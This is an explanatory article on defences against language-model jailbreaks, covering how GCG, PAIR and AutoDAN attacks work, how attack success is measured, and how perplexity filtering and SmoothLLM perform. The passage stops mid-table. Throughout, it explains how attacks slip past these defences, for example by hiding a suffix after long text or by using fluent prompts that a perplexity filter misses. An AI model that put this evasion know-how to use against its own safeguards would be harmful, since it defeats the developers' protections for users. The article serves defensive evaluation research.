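# Which jailbreaks are stopped by perplexity filtering, SmoothLLM, LLM Self Defense and AutoDefense

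## What a jailbreak is and how a defence against one is measured

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Llama 2 declines a plain request for bomb-making instructions, but it may comply if the request is put inside the right role-play or followed by the right string of nonsense. Developers can respond by retraining the model, or by leaving it unchanged and checking its inputs or outputs. Perplexity filtering, SmoothLLM, LLM Self Defense and AutoDefense, all proposed in 2023 and 2024, take the second approach.

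### Why safety training leaves gaps

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, which includes a lot of material it should not repeat. *SG-Bench* (2024) describes the usual procedure for the safety training that follows, in which people mark which of several answers they prefer, with harmlessness among the criteria, and further training makes the preferred answers more likely. Two common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). The developers of Llama 2 also collected hostile prompts, paired them with safe answers and trained the model on the pairs directly. Safety training makes a refusal the likely continuation of a harmful request, but the model usually remains able to write the harmful answer.

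*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two explanations for why jailbreaks work, which later work mostly repeats. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests but also to be helpful, and they penalise it for refusing harmless instructions, so an attacker can add a harmless-looking instruction, such as how the answer should open, that conflicts with refusing. The second is mismatched generalisation. The pretraining corpus covers far more languages, formats and styles than the safety data does, so the model understands many inputs that it never learned to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination, because the combination is less like anything in the safety data.

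Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) report two side results in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that fit the second explanation. First, they took harmful requests with no attack attached and, without changing any letters, split the words into unusual fragments before the model read them. Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, then answered 11% of the requests instead of 6%. Falcon-7B, another open model, showed no such rise. Second, they trained Alpaca-7B further on hostile prompts that people had written. Its compliance with plain harmful requests, the kind of prompt used in the training, fell from 95% to 89%. The training included no machine-made attacks, and compliance with those fell only from 96% to 95%.

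### The attacks

The earliest jailbreaks were hand-written templates that users found by trial and error. Each template set up a role-play or a fictional scenario and had a slot for any request.

Automated attacks followed in 2023. The best known is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), by Zou and colleagues, which leaves the harmful request readable and appends a suffix to it. A search program builds the suffix from tokens, the word fragments a model processes, and keeps the substitutions that make the model more likely to agree. The result typically looks like jumbled code from several programming languages. GCG needs access to the model's weights, but suffixes found on open models often work on closed ones too. It is the standard suffix attack, but it takes a lot of computation. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a single suffix requires about 256,000 queries, or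 some 90 minutes on an A100 graphics processor.

Fluent attacks use ordinary, readable language. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), by Chao and colleagues, one language model writes a prompt for a second model, the target. It receives the target's answer and a score, then rewrites the prompt until the target complies or the attempts run out. PAIR doesn't need access to the target's weights.

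The name AutoDAN belongs to two unrelated methods, both from 2023, and researchers do not always say which one they mean. Liu and colleagues start from readable jailbreak prompts and use a genetic algorithm to create variants by recombining and mutating the most successful ones. Zhu and colleagues use gradients, as GCG does, but search for text that is readable as well as effective. A defence's result against one method does not show how well it would work against the other. *SoK*, a large comparison of jailbreak defences by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), uses Liu's method.

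Wang and colleagues also list families of attack that are less like these standard cases. Some encode the request or translate it into a language with little safety data, such as Zulu. Others spread it over several turns of conversation, each harmless on its own. Prompt injection, where the hostile instructions are in an email or document that the model reads for its user, is a separate problem with its own tests.

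### Where the four defences stand

Without a defence, the prompt goes to the target model and the model's answer goes to the user. A defence adds a checkpoint before or after the model, and if the prompt or answer fails the check, the user gets a stock refusal. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the checkpoint lets the prompt or answer through and the resulting answer is harmful. An attacker therefore has to get past both the model's safety training and the checkpoint with the same prompt.

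Perplexity filtering checks a prompt before it reaches the model. It measures how improbable the text is and blocks the prompt if it is too improbable. LLM Self Defense and AutoDefense use one or more filter models to check the model's finished answer and block it if necessary before the user sees it.

SmoothLLM is harder to place because it also judges answers, though it is usually classed as a defence that acts on prompts. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes characters in each, and sends them to the target model. A classifier then labels each answer as a jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM takes a vote over these labels, so the classifier's mistakes can make the result wrong. Robey and colleagues include this classifier in the algorithm's definition as a function that returns one for an objectionable answer and zero otherwise.

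### What the numbers count

The main figure in this literature is the attack success rate (ASR). Take $n$ attack attempts that produce answers $R_1, \dots, R_n$, and a judge $J$ that returns 1 if an answer counts as a successful jailbreak and 0 if not. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i).$$

The formula doesn't define an attempt. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) separates the average over all attempts from the "top-N" rate, which counts a harmful goal as reached if any of N attempts reaches it. This choice can affect the result more than anything else does. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published comparison on Llama 2 13B in which a new attack scored 89% and GCG 31%. The new attack had 392 tries per request, while GCG had one. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least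 one success in 392 tries is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. They also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B fifty times each at a high randomness setting, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88%, under a slightly different judge.

A perplexity filter returns the same result for a given prompt every time. But SmoothLLM makes new randomly altered copies of the prompt on each attempt, so an attack success rate measured on a single try understates how often an attacker can succeed by retrying.

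An ASR also needs a baseline, because some models comply with harmful requests that carry no attack. Jain and colleagues measured both on three open models of 2023:

| Model | ASR with a GCG suffix | ASR with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 95% |

On Alpaca, the suffix barely raises the ASR, so a defence against suffixes has little to remove. Guanaco answers 31% of the requests even without a suffix, so the 33% ASR left by a defence that paraphrased every prompt does not mean the defence failed.

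A defence that blocks prompts or answers is also measured by its true positive rate, the share of harmful items it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless items it blocks. A filter with a high true positive rate may still prevent little harm, because some of the prompts it flags would have failed against the undefended model. For example, GCG suffixes succeeded only 4% of the time against an undefended ChatGLM-6B, another of Jain's models, so a filter that caught every one would have changed the outcome in one case out of 25. This is a reason to report the rates separately, as *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) does in its audit of defences that act on the prompt.

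A defence that never returns any output has an ASR of zero, as Robey and colleagues point out, so the FPR is needed to show whether a defence also blocks ordinary requests. SmoothLLM garbles the question, which can make an ordinary answer worse without blocking it, so its tests have to measure the quality of answers too.

Three test sets recur. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published with GCG, holds 520 harmful requests, though Robey and colleagues counted 24 that ask for bomb instructions in nearly the same words. JailbreakBench, from 2024, provides harmful requests and a standard judge. AlpacaEval consists of ordinary instructions and yields a win rate, which is how often a judging model rates the tested model's answer above a reference model's. A defence that lowers the win rate gives ordinary users worse answers.

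### The judge can move the score

Early studies judged answers with a list of refusal phrases, which takes little compute. Jain and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer contains none of about thirty strings, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Robey and colleagues do the same for GCG. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) calls this method a weak proxy for compliance, because an answer can avoid every refusal phrase and still contain nothing useful to the attacker.

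This problem affects SmoothLLM. When its random changes are heavy, the target model sometimes cannot understand the question. In one example from Robey and colleagues, with a fifth of the characters changed, Llama 2 replied that the question "contains a series of unrelated words and symbols". The reply gives no harmful help, but it also contains no phrase from the list, so it counted as a jailbreak in the ASR and made the defence look worse than it was.

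Keyword lists can also mistake a successful jailbreak for a refusal. Jain's list includes the word "illegal", so a response that gives a full set of harmful instructions and remarks that all this is illegal would count as a refusal. The list that Robey and colleagues adopted for closed models includes the phrase "awesome coffee", which has no obvious link to refusal.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate of the attack, and let the judge have a true positive rate $t$ (the share of real jailbreaks it recognises) and a false positive rate $f$ (the share of failed attempts it mistakes for jailbreaks). These are error rates of the judge, not of the defence. The expected score is then

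$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet one scores 60% and the other 46%. This happens if the judge has $t = 0.90$ and $f = 0.30$ on the first system, and $t = 0.76$ and $f = 0.16$ on the second. A model with a defence and the same model without it can easily differ in this way, because a defence may change the style of the answers as well as the content.

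By the same formula, if a defence brings $\alpha$ down to zero, the expected ASR is still $f$, the judge's false positive rate. Mu compared six automated judges with human labels on 400 answers from Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under attacks that included GCG and PAIR. The best judge, JADES, agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the answers and had a false positive rate of 5.8%. If that rate carried over, a perfect defence would still score about 6%, and a difference between defences of 2% versus 4% would be too small to separate from the judge's errors. The holistic judge from JailbreakBench did noticeably worse. On a second set of 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, with outright refusals removed, about a third of the answers it labelled as jailbreaks were not. Mu ran most of the judges on one shared model instead of the models their makers chose, so the results measure the judging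 procedures more than the released products.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results for automated judges. It compared four common judges with 6,642 human labels for answers from newer open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B, and found them little better than chance. The classifier from HarmBench, another standard benchmark, agreed with people on only 45% of Llama's answers to plain harmful requests. But people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removes nearly all the easy refusals and probably explains much of the difference from Mu's results. The study is therefore better evidence about borderline answers than about a whole test run. Its finding on attack rankings still applies to whole test runs. An attack that generates thousands of candidate answers and stops at the first one the judge flags will collect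 the judge's false positives. In one comparison, the attack with the highest raw ASR had the lowest after correction for the judge's precision.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also found kinds of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. This is a concern when testing LLM Self Defense and AutoDefense, which themselves work by judging answers. If the filter model inside the defence and the judge outside it fail to flag the same harmful answers, those answers reach the user and are not counted in the ASR.

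Two ASR figures are most comparable when the same judge scored both, but even a single paper can use several judges. Robey and colleagues score GCG with keywords, PAIR with Llama Guard (a safety classifier) and two other attacks with GPT-4. Their figures show how much SmoothLLM helps against each attack, but are a poor guide to which attack is stronger.

### Three things that "stops the attack" can mean

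The weakest claim about a defence is that it stops recorded attack prompts. To test this, someone runs the attack on an undefended model, saves the resulting prompts, and later feeds them to the defended one. Robey and colleagues made their main set of GCG suffixes this way, on undefended Vicuna and Llama 2. Reusing saved prompts saves time, since one suffix takes 90 minutes to make and SmoothLLM needs about four seconds to process it. But the attack produced these prompts without adjusting them to get past the defence.

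A stronger claim is that the defence stops the attack method when someone runs it afresh against the defended system. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish an attack instance, which is one altered prompt, from a jailbreaking method, which is a procedure that uses some system to produce such prompts. The difference is greatest for methods that use feedback, because they can adapt to a defence in a way that a saved prompt cannot. If a filter blocks PAIR's first prompt, the refusal goes back to the attacking model, which generates another wording, so PAIR may get past the filter even without any information about it.

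The strongest claim about a defence is that it stops attackers who know about it and design their attacks accordingly. Against a perplexity filter, such an attacker would penalise improbable text when searching for a suffix. Robey and colleagues call testing against these adaptive attacks the "gold standard", which is the common view in research on adversarial robustness.

Jain and colleagues partly disagree. They distinguish a white-box attacker, who knows every component of the defence, from a gray-box attacker, who lacks key parts such as the weights of the target and filter models. They consider robustness against the white-box attacker an aspiration and too high a bar for many real systems, since companies do keep their weights secret. They would instead limit the attacker's computing budget, and they allow theirs 513,000 model evaluations. A defence that makes an attack require a thousand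 times as much computation is useful even if the attack remains possible. But a budget is based on the search programs of a particular year, and Jain and colleagues concede that the weakness of text optimisers "may rapidly change". A failed adaptive attack therefore shows only that the defence withstood one attacker with a particular optimiser and budget.

A defence that stops every attacker who knows how it works also stops the recorded prompts, because such an attacker could send them. Stopping the recorded prompts does not show that a defence would stop an attacker who knows how it works.

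## Perplexity filtering: blocking prompts that read as unnatural text

Perplexity filtering assumes that attack prompts are improbable text. GCG suffixes usually are, because GCG's search doesn't reward grammar or meaning. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and jumbled code gets very low probabilities. The filter combines these probabilities into one score for the prompt.

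The perplexity score doesn't show what a prompt asks for. A plain request for bomb-making instructions passes the filter because it is ordinary English, and the target model's safety training has to handle it. A perplexity filter can at most remove the extra success an attacker gets from using an unreadable string.

### How the score works

Suppose a prompt has $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and a language model gives token $x_i$ the probability $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ after processing the tokens before it. The log perplexity is the mean negative log probability per token:

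$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

Perplexity itself is the exponential of this number. A perplexity of 33 means that the next token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 33 equally likely ones. The division by $n$ is essential, since without it the sum grows with every token and a long page of good prose would score worse than a short burst of gibberish. (Jain and colleagues print the formula twice, the first time without the division, but the filter they define includes it.)

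The plain filter compares the perplexity of the whole prompt with a threshold, which works badly on long prompts. In an invented example, a request has 100 ordinary tokens, each with a negative log probability of 3.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or a probability of about 3%. It is followed by a 20-token suffix at 9 nats per token, or a probability of about 1 in 8,100.

| Text scored | Mean nats per token | Perplexity |
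|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary tokens | 3.50 | 33 |
| 100 ordinary tokens and the suffix | 4.42 | 83 |
| 1,000 ordinary tokens and the suffix | 3.61 | 37 |
| A window inside the suffix | 9.00 | 8,100 |

The suffix more than doubles the perplexity of the short prompt but adds about four points to that of the long one, well within the normal variation between ordinary texts. An attacker could therefore hide a suffix by placing it after a long story or a pasted article.

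The remedy is to score the prompt in short windows and block it if any window is above the threshold. A window that lies inside the suffix has a perplexity of about 8,100 however much ordinary text comes before it. Jain and colleagues cut the prompt into consecutive chunks of ten tokens. Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, instead slide a window of $W$ tokens along the prompt, one token at a time, and keep the highest value:

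$$\mathrm{MaxPPL}_W(x) = \max_{t}\ \exp\left(-\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=t}^{t+W-1}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right).$$

A sliding window helps with short attack strings because a ten-token string in the middle of a prompt can be split evenly between two fixed chunks. With the numbers above, each chunk would then hold five tokens at 3.5 nats and five at 9, for a mean of 6.25 and a perplexity of about 520. A ten-token sliding window would still reach 8,100 where it covers the whole string. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* applies the idea to single tokens, using their probabilities and the surrounding context to find the adversarial part of a prompt.

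Checking a prompt in windows also raises the risk of blocking harmless text. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 991 sliding windows of length ten, and one high-perplexity window is enough to block it. A windowed filter therefore needs a higher threshold than a plain one, and it is more likely to block long harmless prompts than short ones.

The score also depends on which model calculates it. Jain and colleagues use the target model, which has to process the prompt anyway. Others use a separate, often smaller model, which is the only option when the target is a closed model that does not provide the probabilities of a prompt's tokens. Two models can give the same text very different perplexities, so a threshold of 1,000 in one study can be stricter or looser than the same threshold in another.

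### Tests on GCG suffixes

Jain and colleagues tested the plain and the windowed filter on five open chat models from 2023, each with 6 or 7 billion parameters. They used 20-token GCG suffixes made without any filter in place. For each model, they set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, so that no harmful request without a suffix would trigger the filter. The windowed filter blocked every prompt with a suffix, while the plain filter let through 1% of them on ChatGLM and none on the other four models.

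This test was unlikely to show an advantage for windows because AdvBench requests are single sentences. With 15 ordinary tokens before the invented suffix above, the whole prompt still has a perplexity of about 770. The plain filter does well here because the suffix makes up most of the text. Windows start to matter when the prompt is long or when the attacker tunes the suffix to lower its perplexity.

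To count false positives, Jain and colleagues ran the same filters on the ordinary instructions of AlpacaEval. The share of harmless prompts that each filter flagged was:

| Scoring and target model | Plain filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

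The rates vary a lot between models, possibly in part because of how the threshold is set. The threshold is the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, so it depends on how a model scores one unusual sentence. AdvBench requests are also short, grammatical commands, but chatbot users write many other kinds of text.

Because attacks are rare, an average false-positive rate of 6.3% means that most flagged prompts are harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 carried a GCG suffix and the filter caught every one, it would also flag about 63 of the other 999, so about 98% of flagged prompts would be harmless. Jain and colleagues call the filter "heavy-handed" when used alone and consider it untenable to drop one harmless query in ten. They suggest passing flagged prompts to another defence, such as one that paraphrases the prompt before the target model answers it. A harmless prompt that the filter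 flags would then get a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, tried to reduce the false positives instead. They scored prompts with GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model from 2019. Their attacks were 1,407 prompts generated by running GCG against Vicuna-7B on 67 harmful goals, and 79 jailbreaks that people had written for GPT-4. They compared these with about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven sources, including reading-comprehension questions, coding requests and conversations with GPT-4.

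Nearly 90% of the machine-made prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. All were above 200 except for a group that still contained GCG's starting string of exclamation marks. Alon and Kamfonas found these prompts harmless and set them aside. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Most of these were very short, while a GCG prompt is always fairly long because it consists of a complete request plus a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore gave a classifier each prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. The classifier, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees, so it can learn to flag high perplexity in a prompt of 40 tokens but not in a prompt of three.

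On the test set, the classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks, a true positive rate of about 99%. These attacks include every GCG prompt with a real suffix, whether or not it would have made a model comply, because Alon and Kamfonas wanted to detect malicious users even when their attacks fail.

They do not state a false positive rate for harmless prompts, but their summary score allows an estimate. The score is $F_2$, which rewards catching attacks more than it penalises false alarms:

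$$F_2 = \frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP + 4\,FN + FP},$$

where $TP$ is the number of attacks caught, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number of harmless prompts flagged. The classifier reached 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a single threshold of 1,000 and 83.3% for a threshold of 400. It missed 27 attacks in all, the four machine-made ones and 23 written by people. With $TP = 355$ and $FN = 27$, a score of 94.2% leaves room for only one or two false positives. The harmless part of the test set held about 26,000 prompts, so the implied false positive rate is below 0.01%.

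That figure is far better than Jain's 6% to 9%, and the extra feature and the choice of harmless text probably each explain some of the difference. Two thirds of Alon and Kamfonas's harmless prompts come from one instruction-training dataset, and only about 7,000 are messages from people chatting with GPT-4. The classifier was also trained on other prompts from the same seven sources, so the test does not show how it would handle a new kind of text. Alon and Kamfonas list the lack of data on real interactions as a limitation. The length feature lets the classifier accept short odd prompts, but a long one, such as a pasted error log, has much the same length and perplexity as an attack.

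### Fluent attacks

All 23 human-written jailbreaks in that test set got past the classifier. Their perplexities were in the same range as those of ordinary prompts, as expected of text that a person wrote to be understood. The premise that attacks are improbable text therefore holds for GCG suffixes but not for hand-written templates, which predate the filter.

Automated attacks that produce fluent text made this limitation harder to accept. Writing jailbreaks by hand is slow, and a company can blocklist the successful ones that people often post online. In *AutoDAN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured the attack text from their gradient-based method at a perplexity of 12, against a median of 126 for ordinary user prompts. A threshold low enough to block the typical attack would therefore block more than half of all ordinary prompts.

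Zhu and colleagues also tested the filter at a realistic threshold. They scored more than 20,000 real user prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users, and set the threshold at 884, where the filter flags 10% of them. On Vicuna-7B, the filter cut GCG's success rate on new harmful requests from 96% to zero. The GCG suffixes had an average perplexity of 287,884, so almost any threshold would have caught them. AutoDAN's success rate was 88% with or without the filter. To bring it below 60%, the filter would have needed a false positive rate of more than 90%.

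This test even favoured the filter in one respect, because it scored only the text that the attack had added, whereas in deployment nothing marks where the user's request ends and the suffix begins. The success rates come from checking responses for a list of refusal phrases. Zhu and colleagues found that this method overstates success on Vicuna-7B by about 10%, but that error does not affect whether a prompt passes the filter.

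PAIR should get past the filter because a language model writes its prompts, and text from one language model usually looks probable to another. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives some support from a related setting. It describes the text produced by TAP, a variant of PAIR that searches over a tree of rewrites, as natural language without significant spikes in perplexity.

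The evidence is more mixed for the other AutoDAN, the genetic method by Liu and colleagues. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) used Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B to score whole prompts from four attack methods, then removed the 20% with the highest perplexity. The counts imply 1,040 prompts per method. This filter removed 827 GCG prompts but only two AutoDAN prompts. The AutoDAN tested is probably Liu's version, since the comparison also includes its successor, AutoDAN-Turbo. The cut-off was based on the attack prompts themselves, so it does not correspond to a particular false positive rate on harmless text.

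Mura and colleagues got a different result with a sliding window. They argue that Liu's AutoDAN scores low because its perplexity is averaged over the whole prompt, so the long, fluent template hides short stretches that are much less natural. Their detector scores ten-token windows with a version of Llama 3 8B, and they set its threshold to flag 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts. It easily detected most of the existing attacks in their comparison, including some that rely on long templates. A plain filter's failure against Liu's AutoDAN therefore does not mean that every perplexity filter will fail.

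These results may not generalize. A false positive rate of 0.5% on 600 prompts means three prompts, so the threshold depends on a handful of texts. The harmless prompts came from three instruction-training datasets, where odd text is probably less common than in real use. The detector also did poorly against the paper's new attack, which keeps the request short and changes only some of its words. Those prompts were about as hard to detect as the original harmful requests without any attack. Windows help only when a prompt contains a strange passage that the fluent text around it would otherwise hide.

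*Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 audit, is the newest retest of the premise. It collected 100 jailbreak prompts, including role-plays, personas and hypothetical scenarios, from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records. The audit defines a semantic jailbreak partly as one with the perplexity of ordinary text, so a detection rate near zero follows almost by definition. The more informative finding is that such prompts were easy to collect. Nobody had tuned them to get past a filter, and the assumed attacker did not know the target had one.

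The audit also groups PAIR and Liu's AutoDAN with GCG, as attacks that produce statistically unusual strings in a compact region, usually a suffix. That description fits GCG but not PAIR, whose prompts are in plain language throughout. It partly fits Liu's AutoDAN. Mura and colleagues argue that its prompts contain short unnatural stretches, but most of each prompt is a long, fluent template.

### Harmless text that scores high

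Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a particular model, so harmless text can also score high. Alon and Kamfonas found high scores mainly in single words and short phrases from conversations, particularly those containing code, mathematical expressions, misspelled English, irregular symbols or words from other languages. Perplexity could not be calculated for some one-word messages, such as "Hi", "Yes" and "continue", because there was no earlier token from which to predict them. These messages make sense in the context of a conversation, but the filter scored each message alone.

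A single typing error can push a harmless sentence above a perplexity filter's threshold. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the GPT-2 perplexity of "This film is good" as 136.60. Misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,044.97, above the threshold of about 1,000 that worked best in Alon and Kamfonas's test of a plain filter. Changing "good" to "bad", which reverses the meaning, raises it only to 237.38.

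A single typing error raises the perplexity of a short window more than that of a long prompt, because the window averages over fewer tokens. Suppose an error adds 10 nats to a prompt of 100 tokens at 3.5 nats each. The perplexity of the whole prompt rises from 33 to about 37, while that of a ten-token window around the error rises from 33 to 90. Short windows therefore make it easier to detect a suffix in a long prompt, but they also make the filter more likely to flag ordinary mistakes. Each additional error that adds 10 nats to the same window multiplies its perplexity by 2.7.

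Real text can contain windows far stranger than this. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) slid a ten-token window over 21 examples from two classification tasks, one on spam email and one on harmless chatbot answers. Before any attack, the highest window perplexity in each example was already between 300,000 and 2.7 million. They then appended suffixes from BEAST, an attack that builds suffixes from tokens a language model considers likely. The highest window perplexity rose in only two of the 21 examples, and the average over all windows rose in nine. They conclude that any single threshold would produce many false positives or miss many attacks, and that the filter is not practical on its own.

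The sample has only 21 examples, and they are less varied than that number suggests. Thirteen have exactly the same maximum before the attack, 1.25 million, so they probably share a phrase or a piece of template. BEAST is also a hard test for the filter because it is designed to be less conspicuous than GCG. Still, Howe and colleagues used the same window length and step as Mura and colleagues, who caught most attacks while holding false positives at 0.5%. The two studies used different scoring models and attacks, but they also used different harmless text, and a threshold chosen on tidy instructions may not work on the text people send.

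Half of the ShareGPT prompts had a perplexity below 126, but one in ten was above 884, so ordinary use includes a long tail of improbable text. Services differ in how much of this text they can acceptably block, but the report on Gemini describes even a 1% false positive rate as high. Jain's filters had false positive rates of 6% to 9% on AlpacaEval, whose instructions are cleaner than most real messages.

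Perplexity filters also have a problem with languages other than English, because the score depends on the scoring model's training data. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) tests a detector for machine-written text, not jailbreaks, but it compares two scoring models. The detector did worse with GPT-2 than with GPT-Neo, a later open model with more varied training data, particularly on multilingual text. The paper attributes this to GPT-2's heavy reliance on English, which makes its probability estimates for other languages weaker and less stable. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier also uses GPT-2. A newer multilingual scoring model should reduce the problem for widely spoken languages, though probably less for those with little text online.

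The same property could make the filter look better than it is against some attacks. Alon and Kamfonas suggest that their filter might also catch requests written in a cipher or in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into random-looking letters and digits, but they did not test this. A filter with an English-centred scoring model might also stop a harmful request translated into Zulu. It would block the request because it was in Zulu, so it would also block a Zulu speaker's question about the weather.

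## SmoothLLM: answering randomly altered copies of the prompt

SmoothLLM also targets unreadable suffixes, but it relies on their fragility instead of their low probability. It assumes that a suffix found by search stops working when a few of its characters change. A request in ordinary English usually keeps its meaning after the same changes. SmoothLLM therefore makes small random changes to every prompt and checks whether the target model still complies.

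### Why a few changed characters break a suffix

GCG picks the exact tokens of its suffix. Changing one character can split a token into several others, so the model receives a sequence that GCG never tested. Robey and colleagues encountered this effect when they tried to run GCG against altered copies of a prompt. They could not combine the gradients that GCG needs because the copies had different numbers of tokens.

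To test the premise, the SmoothLLM team took GCG suffixes made for Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B and changed 5% to 20% of the characters in each suffix, without changing the request. At nearly every level, the attack success rate at least halved. Accounts differ on how much further it fell. At 10%, the rate is below 1% for insertions and patches according to the paper's text, and below 1% for swaps according to a figure caption. A post by the same team on the research blog DebugML reports only a tenfold drop. The smaller drop fits better with the two-copy results below, in which 13.9% of attacks on Vicuna survived swaps in both copies.

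A mathematical guarantee for SmoothLLM assumes a strict version of the premise, that every suffix fails once a fixed number of characters has changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra write in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* that this assumption rarely holds in practice.

### The algorithm

SmoothLLM has no way of knowing whether a prompt contains a suffix or where one begins, so it alters the whole prompt. It works as follows:

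1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, independently, alter $q$ per cent of the characters at random.
3. Send every copy to the target model and collect $N$ answers.
4. Have a judge label each answer 1 if it counts as a jailbreak and 0 if not.
5. Take a majority vote over the labels.
6. Return one answer, picked at random, from the winning side.

SmoothLLM can alter a prompt in three ways. A swap replaces characters at random positions with random ones. An insertion adds random characters between the original ones. A patch replaces one unbroken stretch of the prompt. The new characters come from a set of 100 that includes letters, digits, punctuation and spaces.

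If $Q_1, \dots, Q_N$ are the altered copies, $F(Q_j)$ is the target model's answer to copy $j$, and $J$ is the judge, the result of the vote is

$$V = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{N} J(F(Q_j)) > \gamma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\gamma$ is normally one half. Because the inequality is strict, a tie counts as safe.

When a suffix fails, SmoothLLM returns a refusal that the target model wrote in response to one of the altered copies, rather than a stock refusal. It returns a harmful answer if the vote favors the jailbroken responses.

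The number of changes grows with the length of the prompt. An attacker can hide a suffix from a plain perplexity filter by putting it after a long story, but swaps and insertions at 10% will still affect about 10% of the suffix. A patch is less reliable because it can miss the suffix. Robey and colleagues' prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, including a suffix of about 95. A 16-character patch in such a prompt has 153 possible positions, and 58 of them, or 38%, lie entirely within the request.

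### An example with five copies

Take the question "How do I boil an egg so the yolk stays soft?", which has 44 characters. With $N = 5$ and $q = 10$, SmoothLLM swaps four characters in each copy. The copies and answers here are invented:

| Altered copy | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `How do I bo;l an egg so tXe yolk stay4 so%t?` | Boil it for six minutes | 1 |
| `HRw do I boil aj egg so the yo?k stays sof(?` | Boil it for six to seven minutes | 1 |
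| `How dk I b9il an ezg so the yolk s+ays soft?` | Boil it for six minutes, then cool it | 1 |
| `How do I boil an e&& so the 7olk stays Qoft?` | Boil it for about six minutes | 1 |
| `How do I Tozl an %gP so the yolk stays soft?` | I'm sorry, could you rephrase that? | 0 |

Four of the five answers are labelled 1, for jailbroken, even though the question is about eggs. This is because the judge in the code that Robey and colleagues released is a list of refusal phrases, and any answer that isn't a refusal gets a 1. The vote therefore comes out as 1, but the false labels do no harm because SmoothLLM returns an answer from whichever side wins, so the user gets one of the four recipes.

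A judge that looks for harmful content would label all five answers 0, so the request to rephrase would now be in the majority too. The user would still probably get a recipe, but would get the request to rephrase one time in five.

Now suppose the prompt is a harmful request with a GCG suffix, and the suffix still works in one of five copies. The target model refuses the other four, and the user gets one of these refusals. If the suffix had worked in three copies, the user would have received a harmful answer.

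The copies are independent, so the effect of the vote is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the chance that the attack works on a single altered copy. Its chance of winning the vote is then:

| $p$ | $N = 2$ | $N = 5$ | $N = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 64% | 94% | 97% |

With enough copies, the majority vote usually matches the more likely result for a single copy. An attack that rarely survives the changes therefore nearly always fails, while one that usually survives them succeeds even more often. Two copies do better than five in both rows because a tie counts as safe, so an attack has to succeed on both copies. The same rule means that ordinary users are refused more often with two copies, since a single refusal is enough to produce a tie.

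### Results on suffix attacks

Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests against Vicuna and about 51% against Llama 2. With swaps and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. According to the DebugML post, swaps and insertions bring the Llama 2 rate below 1% at around eight copies and $q = 15\%$.

Even two copies help a lot. At $q = 10\%$, Robey and colleagues measured these success rates for GCG:

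| Target model | No defence | Insertions | Swaps | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98.0% | 19.1% | 13.9% | 39.8% |
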